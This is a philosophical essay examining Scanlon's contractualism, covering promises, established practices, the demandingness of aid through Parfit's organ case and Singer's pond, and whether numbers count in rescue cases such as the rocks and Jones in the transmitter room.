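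Salomon doesn't think the man broke a promise to his friend, because he thinks a timely warning would have excused the man, and a warning can't cancel a promise. Someone who promises to drive a neighbour to work if the neighbour mows the lawn is still bound if he announces the next day, before the mowing has started, that he has changed his mind. Salomon concludes that the friend's complaint is about what would happen if the man regularly treated him this way. He therefore tests maxims, the personal policies on which people act, by asking what would happen if one person followed a maxim over time while everyone else carried on as before.

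In *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, Salein (2025) replies that this is still too narrow. He imagines a rich neighbourhood where unusual air currents carry all the litter into a poorer one nearby. One resident's litter makes hardly any difference, even over many years, but all the residents' litter together would make the poorer streets filthy. A resident who litters doesn't take unfair advantage of tidier neighbours either, since the wind keeps the rich streets clean whatever anyone does. It still seems wrong to litter there. Salein thinks contractualists can explain this only if they consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

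Scanlon rejects Sheinman's version mainly because it leaves out security. In the 2025 draft, Scanlon argues that judging principles would amount to judging acts only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed breaking a promise whenever doing so did more good than harm on that occasion. But Paul could reject that principle as long as his wish for assurance counts for something. This shows that the two theories differ, but it doesn't yet answer Murphy's question of why the effects of accepting a principle should count when people may not accept it.

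### Established practices

Scanlon has a better answer for promises. People want others not to hurt them, lie to them, or create expectations and then disappoint them, and they have reason to want this of each person, whatever everyone else does. Paul has reason to want Nadia to take her promises seriously even if the rest of the town breaks theirs, though he would be more secure if everyone kept their promises.

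This account explains why Nadia's promise binds her better than it explains the exceptions, because Scanlon tests exceptions by their effect on people's *general* ability to give and rely on assurances. He might reply that Paul's security depends on which exceptions Nadia herself accepts. That reply would often be enough between friends, but it would help less with a promise from a stranger, when Paul has little to go on except how people usually behave.

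Other wrongs, such as invasions of privacy, do depend on what people generally do. For these, Scanlon relies on his Principle of Established Practices. It is wrong to violate a widely accepted practice if people need some such practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and if the accepted one is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. Everyone has reason to want what the practice protects, and therefore to reject a principle that permits violations. The practice already exists, so this argument doesn't rely on the imaginary compliance that Murphy objects to.

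Scanlon now thinks that most cases in which many small harms add up are of this kind, and admits that he had failed to notice it. One person's contribution to air pollution is usually trivial, but it is wrong because it violates a norm that protects everyone from the combined effect. He agrees with Murphy about the question "What if everybody did that?" A parent can ask it of a child who wants to throw paper out of the car window onto a clean street, because other people are keeping the street clean and the child would be taking advantage of them. It is not a good objection if everybody already drops litter there.

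Scanlon adds the condition that others must be holding back because they recognise the problem. If everyone drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, there would be a terrible traffic jam, but it isn't wrong for one person to do so, because nobody else is staying at home to keep the road clear. Even if everyone accepted convenience or habit as a good enough reason to drive there at that hour, there would be no jam, since very few people would want to.

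When people need a norm but don't have one, Scanlon thinks they have a duty to help establish it. Someone on the filthy street who quietly takes her own litter home hasn't done enough. She should also let others know that she thinks they need a rule and that she is willing to follow it, perhaps by openly setting an example. When several rules would work equally well, she has a duty to help choose one and get people to accept it, but the argument doesn't determine which one.

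Scanlon doesn't discuss Vindictive World, but this duty suggests an answer he could give. A comfortable person there could try to make giving customary, which would remove the charities' grievance, without sending them any money in the meantime. To defend this answer, he would have to stop treating the good effects of universal giving as a reason for her to give now, and instead treat them as a reason for her to help make giving universal.

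## Giving up an organ and saving a drowning child: how much morality demands

Nadia could have avoided her obligation to Paul by not offering him a lift, but nobody can avoid other people's needs that way. Someone with two healthy kidneys could save a stranger's life whether or not she has made any promises. If the stranger can reasonably reject every principle that permits her to keep both, contractualism requires far more of people than most expect.

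Scanlon admits that morality tends to demand a lot under his test, because the test weighs each person's objection against what other people stand to lose, and people in desperate need usually stand to lose more than those who could help them. He also thinks that when philosophers ask whether a theory demands too much, they tend to consider only the people who would have to give something up, who are usually better off. In his view, they should also ask whether people in need have good enough reason to accept what will happen to them if nobody has to help.

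Some philosophers in the contract tradition avoid the problem by using a different test. Gerald Gaus holds that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the matter. A man who thinks the poor deserve their poverty may have no such reason to accept a duty to help them. If so, on Gaus's view, there is no such duty. Gaus thinks respect for the man requires this, but Scanlon asks about respect for the people whose need the man dismisses. Scanlon would rather keep a test that takes their reasons into account, and then see how much it demands.

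### Parfit's Case One

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit describes a case in which Grey could give one of his organs to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. Parfit says most of us would admire Grey for making this gift but wouldn't think that morality requires it. He believes Scanlon's test does require it, because of a claim he finds in Scanlon's 1998 book and calls the *Greater Burden Claim*. According to this claim, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden others much more.

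White would lose many years of life under a principle that lets Grey keep his organ, while Grey would lose only a few under a principle that requires him to give it up. Because White would lose more, White can reasonably reject the first principle, but Grey can't reasonably reject the second. If White can reasonably reject every principle that lets Grey keep his organ, Grey acts wrongly by keeping it.

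White's position may be stronger still. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit urges Scanlon to give more weight to how badly off the people with objections are. If White is 25 and will soon die, while Grey will live to 70 even after the operation, White has more to lose and is also worse off to begin with.

Scanlon points out that the argument would apply just as well to money, property, time and energy, although the case seems special because it involves part of someone's body. The argument's general conclusion, which he calls the General Narrow Benefit Requirement, is that people must always give somebody else a benefit that would be significantly greater than their own loss. A woman would have to give up her savings, her spare room and her Sunday afternoons whenever another person could get clearly more out of them. The requirement is "narrow" because it is based only on how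 a particular act affects the people involved.

### The next person who needs the organ

Scanlon replies that Parfit tested a single transfer when he should have tested a principle. White's extra years are only one effect of living under a principle that forces people to give up organs, and Scanlon says he always meant the Greater Burden Claim to cover the other effects too. He thinks Parfit repeats a mistake that Mill found in Bentham, who judged acts by their specific consequences and overlooked security, which also mattered greatly for promises.

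If White could demand Grey's organ, anyone could demand an organ from anyone who would lose less by giving it up. Everyone would both have this power and be exposed to it. Since Grey might have been the one who fell ill and White the one asked to give, Grey has a reason to want the power and White has a reason to want protection from it.

White would also get less from the principle than he seems to. He may keep the organ only until he meets someone who would benefit from it more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Grey has 40 years left with both organs and 36 with one, while White has 2 years left without a transplant and 22 with one. White receives Grey's organ, but three years later he meets Green, who has 1 year left without a transplant and 31 with one. By then White has 19 years left if he keeps the organ and 2 if he doesn't. He would lose 17 years and Green would gain 30, so the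 principle requires White to give up the organ.

| Invented years of life left | Everyone keeps their organs | Only Grey has to give | Everyone has to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from today | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| White, from today | 2 | 22 | 5 |
| Green, from three years later | 1 | 1 | 31 |

In Parfit's case, White gains 20 years and Grey loses 4. Under the general principle, White gains only 3. Green gains 30, but she can't count on them either, since a fourth patient may be on the way. Scanlon concludes that people have a much weaker reason than Parfit supposes to reject a principle that lets them keep their organs. They also have a strong reason to want to keep their organs without fear of losing them. Given this second reason, he thinks the first is insufficient for rejecting the principle, so Grey may keep his organ, though he allows that others may dispute this.

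He compares the case with one of Kant's, in which a man wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone understood that such promises were permissible, nobody would lend him money in return for one. Similarly, White needs it to be wrong for Grey to keep the organ but permissible for White to keep it afterwards. Kant treats this kind of contradiction as decisive, but Scanlon still asks whether White has sufficient reason to reject the principle after taking the next patient into account.

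The reply has a weakness, however. With the invented numbers, the three people live 72 years in total if everyone has to give, and 43 if nobody does. Someone with an equal chance of being Grey, White or Green could expect 24 years under the demanding principle and a little over 14 under the permissive one. The demanding principle makes White's share less secure, but people do better on average because each transfer gives more years than it takes. Scanlon's case therefore has to rest mainly on how much people want stable possession of their organs, so that they can plan their lives and not dread the next patient.

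Parfit could also amend the principle so that nobody may claim an organ that its owner received from someone else. White would then keep all 20 of his extra years. Alternatively, the principle could require patients to ask first whoever would lose least, usually a person with two healthy organs. If everyone with an organ to spare had to give it up on demand, many more organs would be available than there are now, when healthy people are free to keep theirs. Today, another claimant would probably turn up, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* notes, transplant organs are often scarce and many people who would benefit never get one.

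Scanlon couldn't object much to an amended principle by pointing to the next patient. He could still say that nobody wants to own a kidney only until a stranger needs it more, and that this is a good reason to object. Parfit would ask why it is a better reason than White's wish to live another 20 years.

### The child in the pond

In Peter Singer's best-known example, a man walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. He could pull the child out and would only get his clothes muddy. If Grey may keep his organ because people want to be free from others' demands, perhaps the man could refuse to help for the same reason.

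He can't, because a duty to rescue doesn't make rescues any less valuable. White may have to give up his new organ, but the child won't later have to give up the life that the man saved. The child may one day have to pull someone else out of a pond, but that will only mean muddy clothes. Scanlon therefore thinks the reason to want rescue is clearly sufficient to reject a principle that lets people walk past. He would assess other duties to give aid in the same way, by asking whether people's reasons for wanting to be able to demand help in a certain kind of situation are sufficient to reject a principle that lets others refuse, given everyone's reasons for wanting not to face such demands.

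Much of the help people could give strangers resembles a rescue in this respect. Nobody can demand back a meal that a hungry person has eaten or a vaccination that a child has received. So the argument about the next patient may justify Grey in keeping his organ, but it does much less to justify him in keeping his money. Any limit on what he owes starving people has to come mostly from the sacrifice giving would require of him.

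Sacrifices that are trivial on one occasion can add up. Scanlon imagines someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. She might have to wade in to save a child every week, and more often if other passers-by don't do their share. He doesn't say how many rescues it would take before she could refuse. But he thinks that even if she must go on rescuing children, she could reasonably reject a principle that lets everyone else ignore the problem. They could put up a fence, hire a lifeguard or get parents to keep small children away. He thinks this kind of solution matters even more for international aid.

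This advice is sensible, and people tend to overlook it when they discuss only whether to give. But the woman still has to decide what to do while there is no fence. One answer is Murphy's view that aid is a collective obligation, so each person owes only the share that would be fair if everyone helped. But this view may let her leave a child in the water because she has done her share, which is hard to accept.

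### Choosing for oneself and deciding for others

A critic could say that Scanlon has only moved the moral question. To judge whether the wish to be free from demands is a good enough reason to refuse help, one seems to need a view about how much people owe each other, which is what the test was supposed to settle. Scanlon looks for reassurance in the fact that each person could be on either side. Perhaps the question is really one of prudence, which people could answer by thinking about their own lives. He therefore compares two questions:

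- *Choosing for oneself.* If a woman thinks only of her own life, is the power to demand an organ in certain circumstances a sufficient reason to give up her right to keep her own in those circumstances?
- *Deciding for others.* Is that power a sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets other people keep their organs in those circumstances, given their reasons for wanting to keep them?

If the power isn't worth the burden it would place on her, she can hardly use it as a reason to impose the same burden on everyone else.

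But if the answer to the first question is yes, the second remains open. Suppose Rosa would happily join a scheme whose members can claim organs from each other, while her brother Luis would rather keep his organs and take his chances. Each has sufficient reason for their choice. If Rosa rejected every principle that lets people keep their organs, she would be, in Scanlon's terms, legislating for everyone, and she would take away an option that Luis has good reason to prefer. She would have to take account of his reasons to want control over his organs and to want to make the decision himself.

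Luis's second reason no longer applies when only one choice makes sense. Hardly anyone thinking only of her own life would give up the claim to be saved from drowning in exchange for never having to get her clothes muddy. So a duty to rescue doesn't take away a choice that people have good reason to make, whereas a duty to give up organs might.

The comparison seems right, but it removes the reassurance Scanlon wanted. He could treat the judgment about Grey and White as a matter of prudence if the two questions always had the same answer, but their answers can differ. He points out that the second judgment might still be only a judgment about which reasons are sufficient, and he leaves the matter open.

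It is also somewhat doubtful that everyone is both a potential giver and a potential recipient. A woman whose kidneys have been failing since birth has no healthy kidney to give, so she would lose nothing by giving up the right to keep her own. Scanlon could reply that she might have to pass on any kidney she received. He would have more trouble with someone who has always been poor in a country with frequent famines. She could in principle become a giver but has no realistic prospect of it, and it would be strange to tell her that she too benefits from being free to keep her surplus income.

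### Whether Grey's right needs an explanation

Parfit and Scanlon agree that Grey clearly may keep his organ. It is much less clear how people's reasons for wanting secure possession of their own organs compare with their reasons for wanting a claim on other people's. Scanlon concedes that this mismatch may count against his theory. If the verdict is obvious but the comparison that should explain it is not, the verdict may rest on something else.

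An uncertain explanation can still be correct. People knew that ice floats long before anyone could say why. But confidence in Grey's right doesn't seem to depend at all on the considerations Scanlon mentions. If doctors discovered that White would almost certainly never meet a patient with a stronger claim, Scanlon's argument would be weaker, but few people would feel any less sure that Grey may keep his organ.

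An intuitionist can say that Grey simply has this right. Scanlon cites Judith Jarvis Thomson as holding that such a right doesn't depend on the strength of people's conflicting reasons. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) discusses a surgeon with five dying patients, of whom two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man has the right blood type, but he declines to volunteer when the surgeon asks. Thomson thinks it so obvious that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway that she treats it as "a datum", a premise she doesn't need to argue for. If a moral theory implies otherwise, she thinks the theory needs revision.

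Thomson then alters the story. In one version, five villains have caused the patients' illnesses. In another, the surgeon poisoned all five to inherit their money and now wants to put things right. In a third, the patients are recovering well, but the Mafia will kill them unless the surgeon kills the young man. She still thinks that the surgeon may not kill him. These versions are a problem for utilitarians who try to explain why by saying that killing is itself very bad. Five killings are worse than one, and in the Mafia version the surgeon could prevent five by committing one.

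In her example, the young man would die and the surgeon would have to use force, whereas Parfit's Grey would lose only a few years and only has to agree. Someone could think that nobody may cut Grey open against his will and also that he ought to volunteer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* makes a similar point about property. Even if my owning something means that others can't force me to give it away, I might still be obligated to do so. An intuitionist therefore needs a second datum, that Grey does nothing wrong by saying no. Most people probably accept this when Grey would lose several years, but they might be less sure if he would lose only a week.

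Thomson also makes a point about explanation that creates difficulties for Scanlon. Some utilitarians say that the surgeon's secret would come out, people would stop trusting their doctors, and many would die because they missed check-ups. She doubts that secrets always come out. Even if they did, she says, this would be the wrong explanation, because what makes the operation impermissible is what the surgeon does to the young man. An intuitionist could similarly say that Grey may keep his organ because it is part of *his* body, not because of what would happen under a general principle. Scanlon's explanation is better than the utilitarian one because it includes Grey's own reason for wanting control over his body. But Scanlon arrives at that reason only by considering what everyone has reason to want.

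Scanlon replies by asking what anyone could say to White. If Grey's right is a basic moral fact, White can ask why it should matter to him when he will die because of it. Repeating that Grey has the right won't help. Scanlon thinks Anscombe and Bentham were worried about this sort of emptiness, and that an intuitionist needs some account of what people are thinking about when they judge that Grey may refuse. He suggests that they may be working out how best to understand the standards their society accepts. They value the protection these standards give them and would like to believe that everyone has reason to accept them. Contractualism would then be a revision of ordinary morality, meant to make that belief true.

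White may not find the contractualist justification much more comforting. Grey can tell him that everyone took his reasons as seriously as anyone else's, but White could answer that they misjudged the balance, which is unclear by Scanlon's own account. Still, White could argue with this justification by asking how common further claimants would be or by proposing a principle that protected recipients, whereas he can only accept or deny the right if it is basic.

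An intuitionist can do more than assert the right. She could tell White that a person's body isn't a resource for other people, and that he would say the same if someone wanted to take his heart. This is a good answer, and White might accept it. But she would be reminding him of what he has reason to want, which is close to what Scanlon would tell him.

### Ashford on aid to people in need

In the 1998 book Scanlon accepted a Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong to let something very bad happen to someone if one could prevent it by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. The principle requires saving a child drowning in a pond. It could also require giving a great deal to charity, since a modest donation can help save a life and there is nearly always another life to save.

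Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism*, argues that in the world as it is, contractualist duties to help people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she defends a Stringent Principle, which requires people to prevent something very bad even when doing so takes a great sacrifice. They might have to give most of their income to aid agencies and spend much of their spare time on campaigning and fundraising. Such a life would be hard, but an agonising death is significantly worse, so it is difficult to see how someone could reasonably reject the principle to avoid that life when the alternative is that other people die.

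Scanlon's answer to Parfit doesn't refute Ashford's argument. Parfit considered one transfer and left out the effects of living under a principle, but Ashford's principle already describes a whole life of giving. Scanlon doesn't claim to have refuted her. He says his reply leaves room for specific duties of aid that may be quite demanding, and that this fits her view.

Ashford doesn't think these demands count against contractualism. So many people are in desperate need, and they lose so much if nobody helps, that any theory on which everyone matters equally should require a great deal of those who can help. People who find this conclusion unwelcome may be reacting to the state of the world more than to a fault in the theory. The philosopher David Sobel makes a related point that anyone who calls consequentialism too demanding has to explain which burdens count as especially demanding and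 why morality should put them first. The same applies to the complaint against contractualism. If a principle lets Grey refuse, White loses many years of life, but hardly anyone would call that principle demanding.

Ashford argues against contractualism that it would remain exceedingly demanding in any world that people could realistically bring about, while a plausible version of utilitarianism would become considerably less demanding if the world improved. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based partly on her article, suggests why. An Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls from a plane. A utilitarian can weigh his death against the benefits of flying to millions of passengers. A contractualist who compares objections one at a time can't, because no passenger would lose as much as the farmer does. Even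 a rich and peaceful world would contain accidents like this. Scanlon no longer restricts the comparison in this way, which should make his theory less demanding in such cases.

Contractualists who want a more moderate theory have to explain why someone may go to the cinema when the time and money could have helped to save a life. Rahul Kumar and others have tried to do this by appealing to the importance of having room for one's own projects. If a principle takes all of a person's time and energy, she can object that it doesn't respect her as someone with a life of her own. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a destitute person can object in the same terms to a principle that lets others leave her to starve, since she also has projects and can't pursue them if she dies.

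An appeal to one's own projects may also sound selfish. Bernard Williams thought that some "ground projects" give a person reason to go on living at all, and one might read him as saying that these override any obligation that interferes with them. Scanlon thinks his view is less open to this charge. On his test, nobody's wish to be left alone counts for more than other people's similar reasons to want help they can rely on. People can therefore use the same test that makes morality demanding to argue for limits on its demands.

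Thomas Nagel is less hopeful, and suspects that in the present state of the world there may be no principle of aid that everyone has to accept. The affluent can reasonably reject a principle that requires them to give a lot, and the destitute can reasonably reject one that requires only a little. This would be a deadlock like the one between diary-keepers and readers, and a rich person would act wrongly whether she gave a lot or a little. To avoid it, Scanlon would have to show that one side's objection is insufficient. That would probably usually be the objection of the rich, given how much the destitute stand to lose.

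Scanlon has come to see the pull towards greater demands as a possible strength of his theory. He believes that when people read about a famine and consider how much more they could do, they think that the suffering is bad, but also that they *owe* the victims more help, given how little they would have to give up. Contractualism explains that thought directly, since the victims could object to a principle that let others ignore them.

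An intuitionist can have the same thought and call it an intuition. She may also have the intuitions that there is nothing wrong with going to the cinema and that a child's distance from the pond can't matter much. These intuitions are hard to reconcile. Scanlon would have her ask whether she could defend a lifetime of evenings at the cinema to the people she might have helped. She may find that she can defend some of those evenings, but far fewer than she would like.

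## Saving the greater number, and the injured man in the transmitter room

Suppose a rising tide has trapped five strangers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a woman with a boat has time to reach only one rock. Nearly everyone thinks she should go to the five. Woollard (2014) traces the example to a short 1967 paper by Elizabeth Anscombe.

In an example from Scanlon's 1998 book, the number of people affected seems not to matter at all. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a World Cup match is being broadcast that won't be over for an hour. His injury won't get worse if they wait until it ends. Nearly everyone thinks they should free him at once, whether one million people are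 watching or a hundred million.

These judgments are hard to combine. If the five swimmers' reasons can together defeat the sixth swimmer's, it isn't obvious why a hundred million viewers' reasons can't together defeat Jones's. Philosophers call adding up different people's benefits and burdens *interpersonal aggregation*. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, notes that most consequentialists accept it without limit, so they would let one person die to cure enough mild headaches. Scanlon wanted to avoid that conclusion and still hold that the boat should go to the five.

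### Comparing reasons in pairs

In 1998, Scanlon tested an objection to a principle by comparing it with the single strongest objection on the other side. A smaller version of the rocks case shows the problem with this test. A is alone on one rock, and W and X are together on the other. W objects to a principle that lets the rescuer save A, because W would drown. A has an equally strong objection to a principle that lets the rescuer save W and X, because A would drown. W can't strengthen his objection by mentioning X's death, because only personal reasons count and X's death doesn't happen to W. X is in the same position, and adding a hundred people to their rock would not make anyone's objection stronger.

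The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this reasoning seems to lead to tossing a coin. A coin toss gives everyone an even chance of survival, and any other rule gives somebody a smaller chance. So nobody could reasonably reject the coin toss, even with one swimmer on one rock and five on the other.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) had already defended tossing a coin without relying on contractualism. In his main example, David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin because this gives all six an equal chance and so shows them equal concern. He saw no sense in which five deaths are simply worse than one, since each person stands to lose only his or her own life and nobody stands to lose five.

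Taurek's position has an unwelcome consequence even when only two people are involved. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) sets out Taurek's argument about a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. If the second stranger had to choose, he could permissibly save his own arm. Taurek assumes that other people have the same duties in the situation as the second stranger, so they have no duty to save the life rather than the arm. Parfit replies that the second stranger obviously differs from everyone else because the arm is his, and he may be allowed to favour himself in a way that a bystander may not.

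Anscombe's view was less sceptical. She argued that taking a boat to one swimmer instead of a larger group wrongs nobody unless the choice expresses contempt. Those left behind can't complain that the boat stood idle, since it was saving somebody. But she also thought that "because they are more" is a perfectly good reason to go to the larger group. Munoz-Dardé similarly distinguishes a duty to save the many from a reason that merely makes it intelligible to save them. On such a view, a rescuer has a reason anyone can understand to save five people rather than a sixth, but does no wrong by saving the sixth instead.

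Scanlon wanted to defend a duty to save the greater number, and in the 1998 book he offered a tie-breaking argument for it. If W were alone on his rock, his claim would balance A's and the rescuer could save either one. If X is there with W and the rescuer may still choose either rock, X can complain that she is deciding exactly as she would have if X had never been there. Scanlon argued that X's life should have "the same moral significance as anyone else's", so X's presence has to break the tie.

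Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that X's complaint works only in combination with W's claim. X has no better claim than A, and X's claim breaks the tie only because W's claim already balances A's. So the argument depends on what W and X can say together, but Scanlon had ruled out objections on behalf of a group.

The argument also doesn't show that we must save the pair. Even if X's presence ought to make a difference, a weighted lottery could reflect it by giving A one chance in three and the pair two chances in three. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, takes this objection from earlier critics and adds that the tie-breaking argument treats a group of two and a group of a billion alike. In each case, an extra person breaks a tie, and the argument doesn't explain why abandoning the billion seems so much worse.

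### Counterbalancing and the cost of an objection

Scanlon accepts in the 2025 draft that Otsuka was right. Neither W nor X has a personal reason that is sufficient by itself against A's equal reason. X's complaint about being ignored is not an additional personal reason, though Scanlon now thinks it is a sound objection to comparing reasons in pairs. His new argument still requires that the ground for rejecting a principle be one person's own reason, but it no longer assumes that this person has to consider only the strongest reason on the other side.

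Suppose A wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save W and X. A must consider the reasons against rejecting it, including W's wish to live and X's. Both are reasons for A, so they can add up as the father's two reasons for going home did. Scanlon sees nothing controversial in this, because all the adding happens within one person's decision. He thinks it would be irrational for A to consider W and forget about X.

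To explain why the two reasons defeat A's objection, Scanlon borrows from Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar the idea that equal reasons *counterbalance* each other. A's reason to live counterbalances W's, which leaves X's reason unopposed, so A can't reasonably reject the principle. Kumar says that equal reasons "neutralise" each other, but Kamm prefers to call them balanced, because they are still reasons. If W managed to swim ashore, A's reason would counterbalance X's instead.

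Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, points out that the philosophers in this debate mean different things by comparing people in pairs. One way is to compare only the strongest claim on each side, as Scanlon did in 1998. Another is to pair people off until one side runs out, then see who is left over. The second method favors saving the larger group without adding its members' claims together.

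So far, Scanlon has shown only that the rescuer *may* save the larger group. To show that she *must*, he has to show that someone in that group can reject a principle that lets her save the smaller one. This is harder, and he uses an example with seven people to explain why. A, B and C are on one rock, and W, X, Y and Z are on another. W wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save A, B and C. The reasons of A, B and C count against him. His own reason counterbalances one of theirs, which leaves two. He can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to his own, because they aren't his. By this reasoning, W would have to accept that the rescuer may save three people and leave four to drown.

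Scanlon's solution is to reconsider the consequences of rejecting the principle. If W rejects it, A, B and C will drown, but X, Y and Z will live, and both results must be counted. X, Y and Z's reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C, so W's own reason is left unopposed and is sufficient for rejecting the principle.

| | W objects to letting the rescuer save A, B and C | A objects to letting the rescuer save W, X, Y and Z |
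|---|---|---|
| Objector's own reason | W would drown | A would drown |
| People who lose if the objection succeeds | A, B, C | W, X, Y, Z |
| Others who gain if it succeeds | X, Y, Z | B, C |
| Opposing reasons left over | None | Two, of which A's own reason counterbalances one |
| Outcome | W can reject the principle | A cannot reject the principle |

If there were three people on each rock, the same reasoning would allow the rescuer to go to either one. It wouldn't settle whether she has to toss a coin, since someone might still object to a principle that let her choose people by their looks.

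X, Y and Z can each make W's objection on their own behalf, so Scanlon can answer Anscombe that if the rescuer saves the smaller group, she wrongs all four of the people she leaves behind. Kamm has observed that the wrong seems greater when the larger group has more people in it, and Scanlon explains this by saying that more people are wronged. He thinks the presence of the others on the rock removes the obstacles to W's objection but doesn't make W's reason to live any stronger.

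Any number of people's reasons can therefore count against rejecting a principle, but only one person's reason can be the ground for rejecting it. Other people's reasons can help W by offsetting the reasons opposed to his, but they can't be added to his. Scanlon regards this as the core of what Parfit called the *individualist restriction*, and believes his new argument leaves it intact.

It isn't clear that the asymmetry ever changes what the rescuer should do. Suppose, for illustration, that ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death, and that a doctor can either save one patient's life or protect eleven others from paraplegia. One of the eleven objects to a principle that lets the doctor save the life. His objection succeeds because the other ten counterbalance the death. If only ten patients faced paraplegia, it would fail, because only nine others would remain. Adding up the harms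 would give the same results. Scanlon acknowledges that his theory has moved closer to utilitarianism, but says that the reasons for their verdicts still differ. A utilitarian wants to produce the greatest total, and some people's reasons counterbalance others' only as a side effect. For Scanlon, the rescuer's act has to be justifiable to W.

The argument as he gives it also applies only when the stakes are equal. If the people on one rock were much younger than those on the other, their reasons to want rescue might be stronger, and we could no longer pair them off against the others' reasons. Choosing between preventing deaths and preventing paraplegia requires a figure like the one in my example, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to find it. He points out that everyone who thinks numbers sometimes matter has this problem. But contractualists have an extra worry,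 because the judgment that ten of one harm balance one of the other may be a moral judgment independent of contractualism.

### Whether the intuition came first

A critic could say that Scanlon knew the answer about the rocks all along and adjusted his theory to fit it. Scanlon more or less admits that he used to think contractualism needed repair because it didn't imply a duty to save the five, which seemed clear to him.

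He now says that this underestimated the problem. Contractualists claim that a principle must be justifiable in light of everyone's reasons, and one that lets the rescuer ignore four of the five swimmers is not. So the method of comparing in pairs violated contractualism's own requirement, and Scanlon had a reason to abandon it that didn't depend on the verdict about the boat. That verdict may have prompted him to look for the mistake, but this doesn't show that the method was sound.

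This answer shows why the old method was wrong, but it does less to show why the new one is right, since there is more than one way to take everyone's reasons into account. Parfit argued in 1978 that more people count for more precisely because each person gets equal weight. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, denies that this follows. A rule that declares a tie whenever there is at least one person on each rock also treats everyone equally, in that it would give the same answer if any two people changed places. To get from equality to saving the larger group, one needs another premise, which social choice theorists call *positive responsiveness*. It says that if two options are tied and one of them gains a supporter, that option wins. Muñoz thinks that the balancing argument of Kamm and Scanlon relies on this premise, and that people can reject it without treating anyone as less than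 equal.

Scanlon does offer some support for the premise. One person's reasons usually add up, so if W's reason would leave A with a balanced choice, a further reason on the same side should tip it. That makes the first half of his argument persuasive. The second half, in which X, Y and Z's reasons reduce the burden of W's objection, seems more like a fix to the argument, and Scanlon concedes that it may seem convoluted for such an obvious conclusion. Still, it is hard to see how he could leave those three people out without repeating his original mistake.

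The repair relies on Kamm's ideas of balanced reasons and irrelevant benefits, the second of which Scanlon uses for Jones. Kamm isn't a contractualist, and she found both ideas by comparing cases. An intuitionist could take this to show that the repair came mostly from judgments about cases rather than from Scanlon's theory. Scanlon could reply that he has explained within his theory why Kamm's ideas are correct, by showing who could object to a principle that ignored them.

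Zhang offers a different explanation that also starts from single individuals. He first separates the question of whether facts about numbers can themselves be reasons for accepting a principle from the question of whether a principle accepted on other grounds can require people to count. Someone can answer no to the first question and yes to the second, provided that individuals have personal reasons to want a principle that requires rescuers to count.

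His candidate for such a reason is *equal consideration*. Suppose the rescuer saves A and leaves W and X. She has treated A's life as important enough to justify giving up two others. W's life matters just as much, and saving him would mean giving up only one. So she ought to have found a stronger reason to go to W's rock. If she didn't, W can ask why she was no more willing to save him, when one person would die, than to save A, when two would. W makes this complaint on his own behalf, and Zhang thinks that a lottery would not answer it.

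Zhang and Scanlon disagree about whether W's complaint gets stronger as the group on his rock grows. Zhang thinks it does. If there are a million people on the rock, the rescuer has treated A's life as worth a million others, yet was unwilling to let one person die to save W. Scanlon finds it implausible that anyone's objection could grow in this way. Zhang's view fits the feeling that it would be outrageous to abandon the million, but it is odd that the strength of W's complaint should depend on how many people are with him.

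Taurek would object to an earlier step in Zhang's argument, because he denied its assumption that losing two lives is a greater loss than losing one. Zhang openly accepts this assumption and denies only that the greater loss makes an act wrong by itself, without somebody who can complain of it. That won't persuade anyone who shares Taurek's doubts, so the argument best suits people who already think that more deaths are worse but don't want to treat that as the whole explanation of why an act is wrong.

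### Jones and the football match

Under the old method of comparing objections in pairs, Jones should be rescued, because his hour of agony gives him a far stronger objection than any viewer has to losing fifteen minutes of football. The viewers' combined disappointment may be enormous, but no one person experiences it, so nobody can base an objection on it. In 1998 Scanlon thought both this answer and this explanation were right, and he counted the ban on adding up harms across people as one of contractualism's main advantages over utilitarianism.

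The ban on combining different people's objections is troubling because it applies just as firmly when the many have a great deal to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case based on Parfit's work in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus one day. Compared one by one, the single person has the strongest objection, because an extra day of agony is a serious harm. Condemning the million for that reason would be grotesque.

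In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit uses two medical cases to argue that the ban gives the wrong explanation even when it gives the right answer. Jack and the other patients are all 25. In the first case, Jack will die at 30 without treatment and the others will live to 70. Doctors can either enable Jack to live to 70 or enable the others to live to 75. Plausibly, they should treat Jack, at least if there aren't very many others. Comparing the patients in pairs supports this, since Jack would gain 40 years and each of the others only 5.

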